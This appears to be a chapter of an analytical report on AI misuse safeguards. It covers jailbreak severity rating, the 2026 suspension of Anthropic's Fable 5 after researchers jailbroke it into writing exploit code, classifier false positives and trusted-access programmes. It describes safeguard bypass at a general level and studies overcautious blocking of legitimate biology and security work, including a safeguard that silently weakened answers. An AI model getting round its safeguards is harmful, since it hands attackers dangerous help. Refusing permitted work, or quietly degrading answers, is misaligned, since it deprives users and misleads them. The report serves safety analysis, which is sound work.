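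The hours people spend trying to jailbreak a model also grow quickly after release. If 10,000 people each spend six minutes a day trying to jailbreak a popular model, they put in 1,000 hours every day. Most will be less skilled than professional testers, but they can share what they learn, and only one of them has to succeed.

Hours of testing that turn up no universal jailbreak are still useful evidence that a casual attacker is unlikely to find one quickly. They also allow a rough comparison between two models if similar people attack both under the same conditions. The hours would be more informative if developers also reported the testers' skill and tools, the longest continuous effort and how far the best attempt got. A developer could also plant a known weakness in a test version, because if the testers miss it, their failure to find other weaknesses is little evidence that none exist.

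## Rating jailbreaks and deciding when one should stop a release

If every model can be jailbroken in some way, a developer that refused to release any model with a jailbreak could never release a model. A safety bar therefore needs a rule for deciding which jailbreaks are serious enough to stop a release. No agreed rule existed in June 2026, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was and Anthropic had to withdraw two models it had just released.

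### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests within the safety margin, which are probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic considers most of these low to moderate in severity, because an attacker can't do much else with them. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

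Suppose three people jailbreak Heron 3, the invented model from earlier. The first gets it to point out a well-known mistake in a short program. The second gets a working attack on one company's payroll software, but the method fails on everything else. The third finds a method that works for almost any cyberattack. The developer can probably wait for a routine update to fix the first jailbreak, but it should fix the second quickly and may have to take the model offline because of the third.

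A jailbreak's depth matters as well as its breadth. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, describes depth as whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 gained depth when it moved from single harmful answers to multi-step work.

### The suspension of Fable 5

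Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Within days, researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

The finding soon reached the White House. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the officials decided to restrict access with President Trump's approval, according to a Wall Street Journal account in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. An administration official told Axios that the government had earlier pressed Anthropic to pause the release and that the company had declined, as the conservative site RedState reported in *Trump Administration Slaps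 Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026). Anthropic did not mention such a request in its public statement on the suspension.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, as the law firm Mayer Brown explained in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer who was testing the connection once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

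On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The public had had access to Fable 5 for about three days before losing it for almost three weeks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

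### The government's reasons

The government explained little in public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. According to HEAL Security, a cybersecurity news site, the letter's legal basis was the risk of foreign military intelligence using the models. CNAS noted that the administration also said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

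Officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

This argument has some merit. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so only safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic had reserved for a few partners. If one team found a gap within three days, another might soon find a larger one. Officials could not know on June 12 how far the method would go, and waiting for a full investigation would have left the model available.

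But the argument about adversaries would apply to every model, because researchers can jailbreak all of them. Anthropic said that if the whole industry had to recall models over narrow jailbreaks, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government also did not apply the standard consistently. The R Street Institute, another think tank, pointed out that the technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls. According to CNAS, AISI had even found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April, after six hours of testing. The two cases differ somewhat, because a gap in Fable 5's safeguards could expose a model that is much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. The most important factual question is therefore whether the gap Amazon found did expose those abilities.

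### How serious the finding was

Anthropic repeated the tasks from Amazon's report with other models. Its older Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside experts reached similar conclusions. Anthropic gave the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and says Anthropic did not pay her. In her account, which Willison quotes, the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. She thought they had asked only for ordinary defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, talked to technical staff involved in the dispute and told Axios that the findings did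 not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter he organised against the restrictions.

These assessments are good evidence that the results in the report gave attackers little or nothing new, but weaker evidence about the method. If a strong model and a weak one both find an easy flaw, that doesn't show whether the method would have got more out of the strong model on a harder target. A better test would have used flaws that Mythos 5 could find and the other models could not. Anthropic says the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the tasks in the report. The government may also have had concerns beyond the report, since CNAS says several other companies had jailbroken the model. CNAS still regarded the severity as contested on June 26.

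Anthropic's first account was also less complete than its second. On June 12 it described a demonstration that found a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities. On June 30 it added that the model had written code to exploit one of them. The addition matters because Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block, but treats finding flaws that other tools can already find as low-risk. The exploit code might therefore count as a narrow harmful jailbreak, judged by the type of task. Anthropic called the whole finding minor because it gave an attacker nothing dangerous.

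### The classifier that followed

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Tom's Hardware also reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls.

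The 99% figure applies to one known technique. It doesn't measure how often the classifier would stop a new technique, or even a determined attempt to vary the known one.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Moussouris had predicted a similar problem, arguing that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. If Anthropic was right that much weaker models could do the same work, the classifier prevented very little misuse. Its main benefit was probably helping to persuade the government to let the model return.

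### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which it had been working on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, numbered from 0 to 4. CJS-0 is for findings that are merely informational. The levels above it run from low severity at CJS-1 to critical at CJS-4, with medium and high in between. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four axes:

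| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
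| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

The first and third axes concern different skills. Capability gain depends on whether the output helps people who already know how to hack, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled an attacker must be at prompting AI models. Capability gain is lower if only some of the outputs work and it takes an expert to pick them out.

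Raters score a jailbreak's capability gain first. If the gain is zero, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Suppose a method for jailbreaking Heron 3 is widely available online, works on the first try and covers hundreds of tasks, but gives people only what a free security scanner would. It would be rated CJS-0, although it would score high on the other three axes and might look like an emergency without this rule.

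If there is some capability gain, the rater adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. This level is a minimum. Judgement can raise it but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise a level:

- the model has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software;
- the developer has no way to fix the jailbreak soon;
- the jailbreak makes other unfixed ones materially more dangerous.

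This rule stops a developer from calculating a high score and then deciding that the jailbreak is less serious than the score indicates. It also partly corrects a weakness of adding scores. A slight gain anyone can use may get the same total as a very large gain only a skilled team can use, although the larger gain may be far more useful to a hostile government.

According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a public prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, at one end of the scale, and an example of a common database attack that already appears in tutorials rates CJS-0, at the other. On Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's finding would presumably also rate CJS-0. The speed with which researchers found it seems to have alarmed officials, but that speed would count only under discoverability, and the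 scoring would stop before reaching that axis.

### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a critical flaw in Log4j, a widely used tool for recording what a program is doing. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines cases in which a jailbreak gets an AI model to find this flaw on different dates.

In the example, no other tool or model can find Log4Shell in December 2021. The jailbreak's capability gain is large because it gives an attacker a way into a huge number of systems that nobody yet knows how to protect. Today the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it, so an attacker gains nothing by getting the same answer from a jailbroken model. The capability gain is zero, and the rating falls to CJS-0.

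The example also shows why raters need to use judgement with the scale. If the 2021 jailbreak worked only on this one flaw, it would score zero for breadth. It might also be hard to use and secret, which would lower the total further. But a single undisclosed flaw of this kind could cause enormous damage, so a sensible rater would raise the level.

### Objections to the scale

Because the baseline moves, a jailbreak's rating can fall while the danger to the public grows. Suppose Heron 3 and a rival model can both find flaws that no earlier tool could. Each developer could then rate a jailbreak of its own model at zero by pointing to the other's model. Capability thresholds usually avoid this problem by using a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021. A moving baseline still makes sense for deciding what to fix urgently, since engineers shouldn't rush to block something a free scanner already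 does. But ratings from different years aren't comparable unless each comes with its date and a list of the tools in the baseline. The baseline should also include only what other models do without a jailbreak, because otherwise a company could excuse its own weak safeguards by pointing to another's.

Developers would also be rating their own failures. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a security newsletter, compares this to software vendors scoring their own vulnerabilities and recommends giving the scale to an independent standards group. The rule against lowering a score doesn't solve the problem, because a developer can choose low scores for the axes initially. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and judge its severity. That would probably be better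 than self-rating, although a government can have motives of its own. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility toward Anthropic raised questions about whether security concerns were the real reason for the controls.

Several low-rated jailbreaks could also add up to a serious one. For example, one jailbreak might get Heron 3 to find a flaw, another to write the attack, and a third to help the attacker avoid detection. Each might be rated CJS-1, but together they cover most of a break-in. The draft lets a rater raise the level for such combinations, but somebody has to notice them, which requires a shared record of every unfixed jailbreak. It is also unclear whether a rater may raise the level of a jailbreak rated zero, even if it supplies the missing step in a longer attack.

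None of the four CJS axes measures whether attackers are actually using a jailbreak. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, has the same gap. Security teams have long used it to decide what to fix first, but Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random, partly because the score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. The CJS axes also leave out what the jailbroken model is connected to. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of a model that controls a company's servers.

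In late November 2026 Anthropic still described the scale as an early draft, and no other developer was known to have adopted it. Other scales use different criteria. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from Mozilla's bug bounty programme 0DIN, rates a jailbreak as more severe if it works on more companies' models. Anthropic's scale would lower the rating if the same help were widely available from other models. A technique that works on every company's models could therefore be rated serious on 0DIN's scale and trivial on Anthropic's.

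### From a rating to a decision

Agreeing on a jailbreak's rating would not settle whether it should stop a release. Anthropic says it would begin preliminary measures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class, for example one that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks. It hasn't said which level would delay a launch or make it withdraw a model. CNAS lists possible responses ranging from fixing the single jailbreak, to restricting access to people who have verified their identity, to a public shutdown.

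The developer of Heron 3 could commit in advance to delaying the launch if testers find a jailbreak rated CJS-3 or higher, and to taking the released model offline if it cannot contain a CJS-4 jailbreak within a day. The stricter rule should apply before launch, because a delay does much less harm than taking a model away from people who already depend on it. Under either rule, a jailbreak like the one Amazon reported would not be grounds to delay Heron 3 or take it offline unless outside testers could show that it gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

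## What misuse prevention costs legitimate users

The classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report stopped one jailbreak, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Developers face this trade-off with every classifier. A classifier scores how likely each request is to be harmful, and the system blocks requests that score above a cut-off the developer chooses. A lower cut-off catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, which are called false positives. To improve on both counts, the developer needs a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless requests.

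### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Suppose Heron 3, the invented model from earlier, handles a million sessions a day, and 100 of them are malicious. Its classifier blocks 90% of the malicious sessions and 1% of the harmless ones. That comes to 90 malicious sessions and 9,999 harmless ones a day, so the classifier blocks about 111 harmless sessions for every malicious one.

| Heron 3's classifier | Malicious sessions blocked, of 100 | Harmless sessions blocked, of 999,900 | Harmless share of all blocked sessions |
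|---|---|---|---|
| Original cut-off | 90 | 9,999 | 99.1% |
| Stricter cut-off | 98 | 49,995 | 99.8% |
| Better classifier | 98 | 1,000 | 91.1% |

The stricter cut-off stops eight more malicious sessions and interrupts about 40,000 more harmless ones, or 5,000 for each extra malicious session. The better classifier stops the same eight while blocking far fewer harmless sessions than before. Even so, about ten in eleven sessions it blocks are harmless, because harmless sessions are so much more common.

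A single flag is therefore weak evidence of misuse. If the developer banned everyone the original classifier flagged, more than 99% of the banned users would have done nothing wrong. This is a good reason to respond mildly to one flag and reserve bans for accounts that show a pattern.

### Anthropic's four classes of cyber request

A developer must also decide what the classifier should count as harmful. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four classes:

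| Class | Examples | Intended treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system | Block everything | Attackers gain far more than defenders, or the possible harm is very high |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, meaning a trial break-in; developing an exploit | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate | Professionals do this work daily, but it imitates an attack, and only context separates the two |
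| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction | People mostly use these abilities for defence |
| Benign | Debugging; installing security patches | Allow everything | There is little or no chance of abuse |

The classes depend mainly on who gains from the help, so requests about the same subject can fall into opposite classes. For example, taking malware apart to see how it works is benign, but debugging it is prohibited. Anthropic also prohibits some tasks that defenders do regularly, such as testing whether an attack can evade antivirus software, because these tasks are common in real attacks and can do great harm.

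The line between high-risk and low-risk searches for software flaws is probably the hardest to apply. Anthropic classes a search as high-risk if other widely available models couldn't easily find the flaw, and low-risk if they could. But nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until it has been found, so the classifier has to estimate the difficulty from the request and the model's work so far. The line also moves whenever another company releases a better model.

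In high-risk work, even a better classifier can't always tell a professional from a thief, because the two may send identical requests. They differ in who is asking and whether the system's owner has given permission.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin includes much of the low-risk class and some of the benign class. Anthropic says a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through.

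The margin protects in two ways. If the classifier slightly underestimates the danger of a harmful request, the score may still be above the cut-off. And a minor jailbreak gets an attacker only as far as the margin, where there is little or nothing of value.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The underlying model was better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other, so criminals had more reason to attack its safeguards and could do more damage if they succeeded. Anthropic also wanted to make the model's other abilities available without waiting for a more precise classifier. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the safeguards as overeager and aimed at avoiding false negatives, which are harmful requests that a classifier misses. Anthropic had said much the same and predicted that the blocks would frustrate users.

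### What users lost at launch

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, which is called fallback. At launch, this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic used fallback much more broadly in biology and chemistry than in other subjects, sending most requests in those fields to Opus 4.8. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of weapons questions, but it was no longer certain this was enough, because the models had become better at real scientific work and well-resourced groups might seek help with risky research.

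Anthropic stored all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, which was a drawback for every business customer, including those whose requests never triggered a classifier and those who used the model through another company's cloud service. Anthropic promised not to train new models on this data and to log every time an employee looked at it. The storage was still a substantial change for a bank or hospital that had relied on Anthropic to store nothing.

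Before releasing Astra, OpenAI gave a similar warning that the extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. They could also interrupt long-running agents and tasks that didn't seem related to cybersecurity. Some of these interruptions come from the monitor that looks for unauthorised actions by the model itself. When that monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that another company's software sent through the API stops.

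These interruptions also reduce what a model can accomplish. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1, with its safeguards on, scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long coding tasks. Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards, scored 60.9%. If the safeguards caused the whole gap, they reduced the number of tasks the public version completed by about a twelfth.

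### Why the average is misleading

A classifier that interrupts less than 5% of sessions on average could affect all users occasionally or a few users almost all the time. Suppose biologists and security workers account for 4% of Heron 3's sessions. If the classifier interrupts all of their sessions and no others, the model is useless to them, but the developer can truthfully say that the classifier affects only 4% of sessions.

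Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, a post on the software company's blog, objects to Anthropic's figure because security teams "are not a representative sample of sessions". Anthropic's own tests show how much help these teams could lose. On a test involving flaws in Firefox, Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time and Fable 5 scored zero. Anthropic turned off Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 for this test, so in ordinary use a security worker would still get whatever help Opus 4.8 could provide.

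Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August many cyber defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models, not just one company's. OpenAI tracks part of this burden with an internal measure called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. According to The Next Web, it counts how often a model completes requests for work such as building exploit chains or bypassing a login. This kind of figure is much more useful to a security team than an average across all sessions.

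An independent test gives the clearest picture of Fable 5's early biology safeguards. For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, researchers took 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard academic benchmark, and put each one to both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8:

| Subject | Questions that Fable 5's classifier blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
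| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The questions that Fable 5's classifier blocked included one about natural selection among giraffes and one about how many phases can exist together in a mixture of three substances.

The overall rate of 36% is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers chose half the subjects for being close to biology or chemistry. They found it striking that the classifier blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but with 15 questions in each subject, the difference could be due to chance. Anthropic also later said it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so the result is less of a malfunction than it looks. The test is good evidence of how that decision affected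 users such as students and nurses.

The computer security questions tested textbook knowledge, which Anthropic classes as benign. A professional who asks the model to probe a real system is making a very different request, so the zero for computer security doesn't mean that security workers had no trouble.

### Refusal, fallback and partial answers

How much a false positive harms a legitimate user depends on how the system responds to the flagged request. A plain refusal keeps help from an attacker, but it also keeps it from a legitimate user, who is sometimes in the middle of a long task.

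Fallback is usually much better for the user. It is also fairly safe, because an attacker whose request falls back to the weaker model could have used that model directly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that Fable 5 passes to it. OpenAI has also used fallback, and its *Cyber Safety* describes a system that sends high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with less cyber ability.

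But the weaker model may also be dangerous. By August, biology requests to Fable 5 were falling back to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic treats as capable of helping with known biological weapons. The fallback is therefore only as safe as Opus 5's own safeguards. As fallback models become more capable, developers will find it harder to choose one that is both useful and harmless.

Fallback also doesn't always work. In the test with academic questions, which researchers ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a blocked question produced an error message instead of an answer from Opus 4.8. The researchers warned that one such error could halt a whole job shared by several AI agents. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where its safeguards intervened.

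The same model can instead give a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details. Somebody who asks how a toxin paralyses muscles might get a full explanation of the biology but nothing about how to produce the toxin. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to respond this way, using a method it calls safe-completions. The training focuses on whether the answer is safe, so the model doesn't have to infer whether the user means harm. Compared with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, GPT-5 was safer, especially on dual-use requests, and substantially more helpful. Its remaining failures were also less severe.

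An answer that leaves out some details seems the best response for students and patients, who rarely need them. It is much less useful to a toxicologist, who may be asking for exactly those details. This approach also relies on the model's judgement, so a jailbreak that affects that judgement could make the model give the full answer.

Anthropic briefly tried a fourth response, limiting the model without telling the user. Fable 5 launched with invisible safeguards on some work related to developing AI models. Several prominent AI researchers objected, and one critic quoted in Fortune (2026) said that concentrating such abilities slows scientific and technological progress. Within days Anthropic made the safeguards visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement reproduced by Willison.

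Anthropic had a practical reason for originally choosing an invisible safeguard. Attackers can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be more robust and takes longer to build. An invisible one can cover a narrower set of requests and so produce very few false positives. But a user who doesn't know that an answer is deliberately weak may trust it, or waste days looking for a mistake elsewhere. Even a rare false positive could therefore do serious damage to a user's work, and the user would not know to report it.

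### Changes since the launch of Fable 5

In August 2026 Anthropic reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. People could then ask Fable 5 about symptoms, lab results and school biology with far fewer interruptions.

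Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. If that is right, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic considers harmless enough to allow, as the Heron 3 example would lead us to expect. But Anthropic did not say how many more harmful requests the new classifier misses, if any, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from distinguishing harmful from harmless requests more accurately and how much from a looser cut-off.

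The update did little for professional biologists. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Fable 5.1 brought a similar improvement in cybersecurity. Anthropic told users of Claude Code to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from its cyber safeguards. Elsewhere in the same announcement, it described the change as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure because some interruptions are correct. Part of the decrease also came from new rules that allow Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, but not to develop exploits for them. The decrease is good for defenders, but it doesn't show that the classifier makes fewer mistakes on the requests it still covers.

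Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin than Fable 5 but reported fewer false positives. Both can be true because Anthropic's system card counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier wasn't intended to block that use. A harmless request that Anthropic blocks on purpose, as part of the margin, may not count. According to the system card, Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

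Anthropic also eased the storage rule for business customers. It developed a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account, where by default the customer's staff do any human review. Eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until this system was ready.

Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, still has strong biology and cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs biomedical research and security organisations to apply for Mythos instead. Fallback also still affects the public version's performance. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026), OpenAI said that Fable 5.2's score on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, excluded nine tasks that had run with a fallback model.

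OpenAI moved in the stricter direction with GPT-6.2 the same month, tightening limits on high-risk cyber help. It acknowledged that this might restrict some legitimate vulnerability research and security testing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it adjusted the models' refusal boundaries after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". A developer that can't quickly make a model harder to jailbreak can make it refuse more requests instead, but legitimate users then get less help.

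### When overblocking makes people less safe

Safeguards against misuse can make legitimate users less secure as well as inconvenience them. If a safeguard stops a hospital's engineer from finding a flaw in the hospital's software, a criminal may find it later. Anthropic agrees that, in general, responsibly disclosing a flaw helps the people who repair software more than it helps attackers, and notes that the US government has long held this view.

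Medical researchers also have legitimate reasons to work with pathogens and toxins. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocks dangerous-looking biology will block this work too. Researchers could lose considerable help. Anthropic says Mythos 5 made parts of the company's own drug design work about ten times faster. In a study of 14 protein targets, nine yielded strong drug candidates.

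Anthropic replies that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A researcher who can't use Fable 5 today can use Opus 5, ask a colleague or wait for a better classifier, but nobody can undo an epidemic. Anthropic also argues that without broad safeguards, it would realistically have had to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months. Compared with that delay, launching with biology blocked left biologists little worse off and gave other people a better model sooner.

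This argument is strong for catastrophic harms, as the Heron 3 example shows. If each unnecessary block wastes $2 of a user's time, the stricter cut-off costs about $80,000 a day and stops eight more malicious sessions, or $10,000 per additional session stopped. If one malicious biology session in a million led to an epidemic that did $1 trillion of damage, stopping one such session would be worth $1 million on average. The developer should accept the false positives even if the $1 million estimate is fifty times too high.

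The balance is less clear in cybersecurity, because blocking harmless sessions can also keep defenders from preventing attacks. Suppose 400 of the 40,000 extra harmless sessions that the stricter cut-off interrupts belong to defenders checking their own software. If one in 20 of these defenders would have fixed a serious flaw that they now miss, the stricter cut-off stops eight malicious sessions but leaves 20 flaws open. Switching defenders to the weaker model reduces this loss, because it will find some of the flaws, but not the difficult ones for which they most need the stronger model. A stricter cut-off could therefore increase the total harm from cyberattacks.

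Lost time also can't always be recovered. If a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year, a three-month delay would mean about 250 more deaths. A severe epidemic would kill far more people, but the deaths from delay are just as permanent and more certain. The case for broad blocking in biology therefore depends on how long the blocking lasts. Anthropic took two months to restore answers to most everyday questions about health and biology, but in November, five months after the launch, professional biologists still had to apply for special access to use the model's full abilities in their field.

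## Wider access for vetted users

A professional and a thief may send identical requests, so a developer may keep a strict bar for the public and lower it for people it has vetted. This is called trusted access.

Suppose 10,000 people want Heron 3, the invented model from earlier, to help with penetration testing, and 100 of them are criminals. If the developer blocks everyone, 9,900 professionals lose the model's help. If it vets them and approves 8,000 professionals and 2 criminals, most professionals get help and 98 criminals don't. But the two approved criminals no longer need a jailbreak. In the earlier formula for residual risk, vetting lowers N, the number of attempts, but raises p, the chance of success, for any criminal the developer approves by mistake.

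Vetting therefore works best alongside other safeguards. When OpenAI announced plans for tiered access in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), it argued that it could not rely on vetted access alone.

### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

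Anthropic said it limited access because it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it wanted to try new ones first on a less risky Opus model. It also said it expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to less careful developers, so it wanted defenders to start fixing software at once.

Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives some idea of how it chose them. It estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than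 100 million people.

### One model in two configurations

In June, Anthropic released a model to the public as Fable 5, which passes exploit development to a weaker model. It released the same model to its Glasswing partners as Mythos 5, which does exploit development itself. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists that removes the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cyber safeguards. Lifting only the safeguards that interfere with a person's work limits the damage if the developer has approved the wrong person.

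The timing of the public release is hard to explain from Anthropic's statements. On June 2 Anthropic said that its safeguards were not robust enough for a general release and that it knew of no other developer whose safeguards were. On June 9 it said that Fable 5's safeguards were robust enough. Anthropic had been improving its safeguards for months and may have finished testing them that week, but it did not say in either announcement what had changed.

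OpenAI offers vetted users looser safeguards and some separate models. One of these models, GPT-5.6-Cyber, has more training in finding and exploiting flaws, CyberScoop reported. A jailbreak of OpenAI's public model would not give users the benefit of that training. Anthropic's approach depends more on its public safeguards, because a jailbreak of Fable 5 might expose much of what Anthropic reserves for its partners.

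### What the programmes check and allow

At first, Anthropic chose its Mythos partners itself. Since October 6, security workers have been able to apply for access to Mythos models through one of three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes. Glasswing members are moving to the highest tier. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, with two tiers that it launched in August.

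| Tier | Who can join | What the developer considers | What becomes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration, the applicant's security work, and an organisation's login security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also proof of skill in offensive security, background checks and control of staff devices | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
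| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, for up to 25 users | Also authority to test those systems, in a review with the US government | Tests of power grids, flight systems and bank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Identity, intended use, risk, and the applicant's ability to improve security for others | Fewer refusals on older models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
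| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | The same factors | Fewer refusals on Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra too, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber |

Some limits apply in every tier. Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and election interference, and approval for cyber work doesn't loosen its biology safeguards. OpenAI's models refuse some requests even in Daybreak Red. OpenAI allows work only on systems the user owns or has permission to test, and it bars approved users from passing access on to customers.

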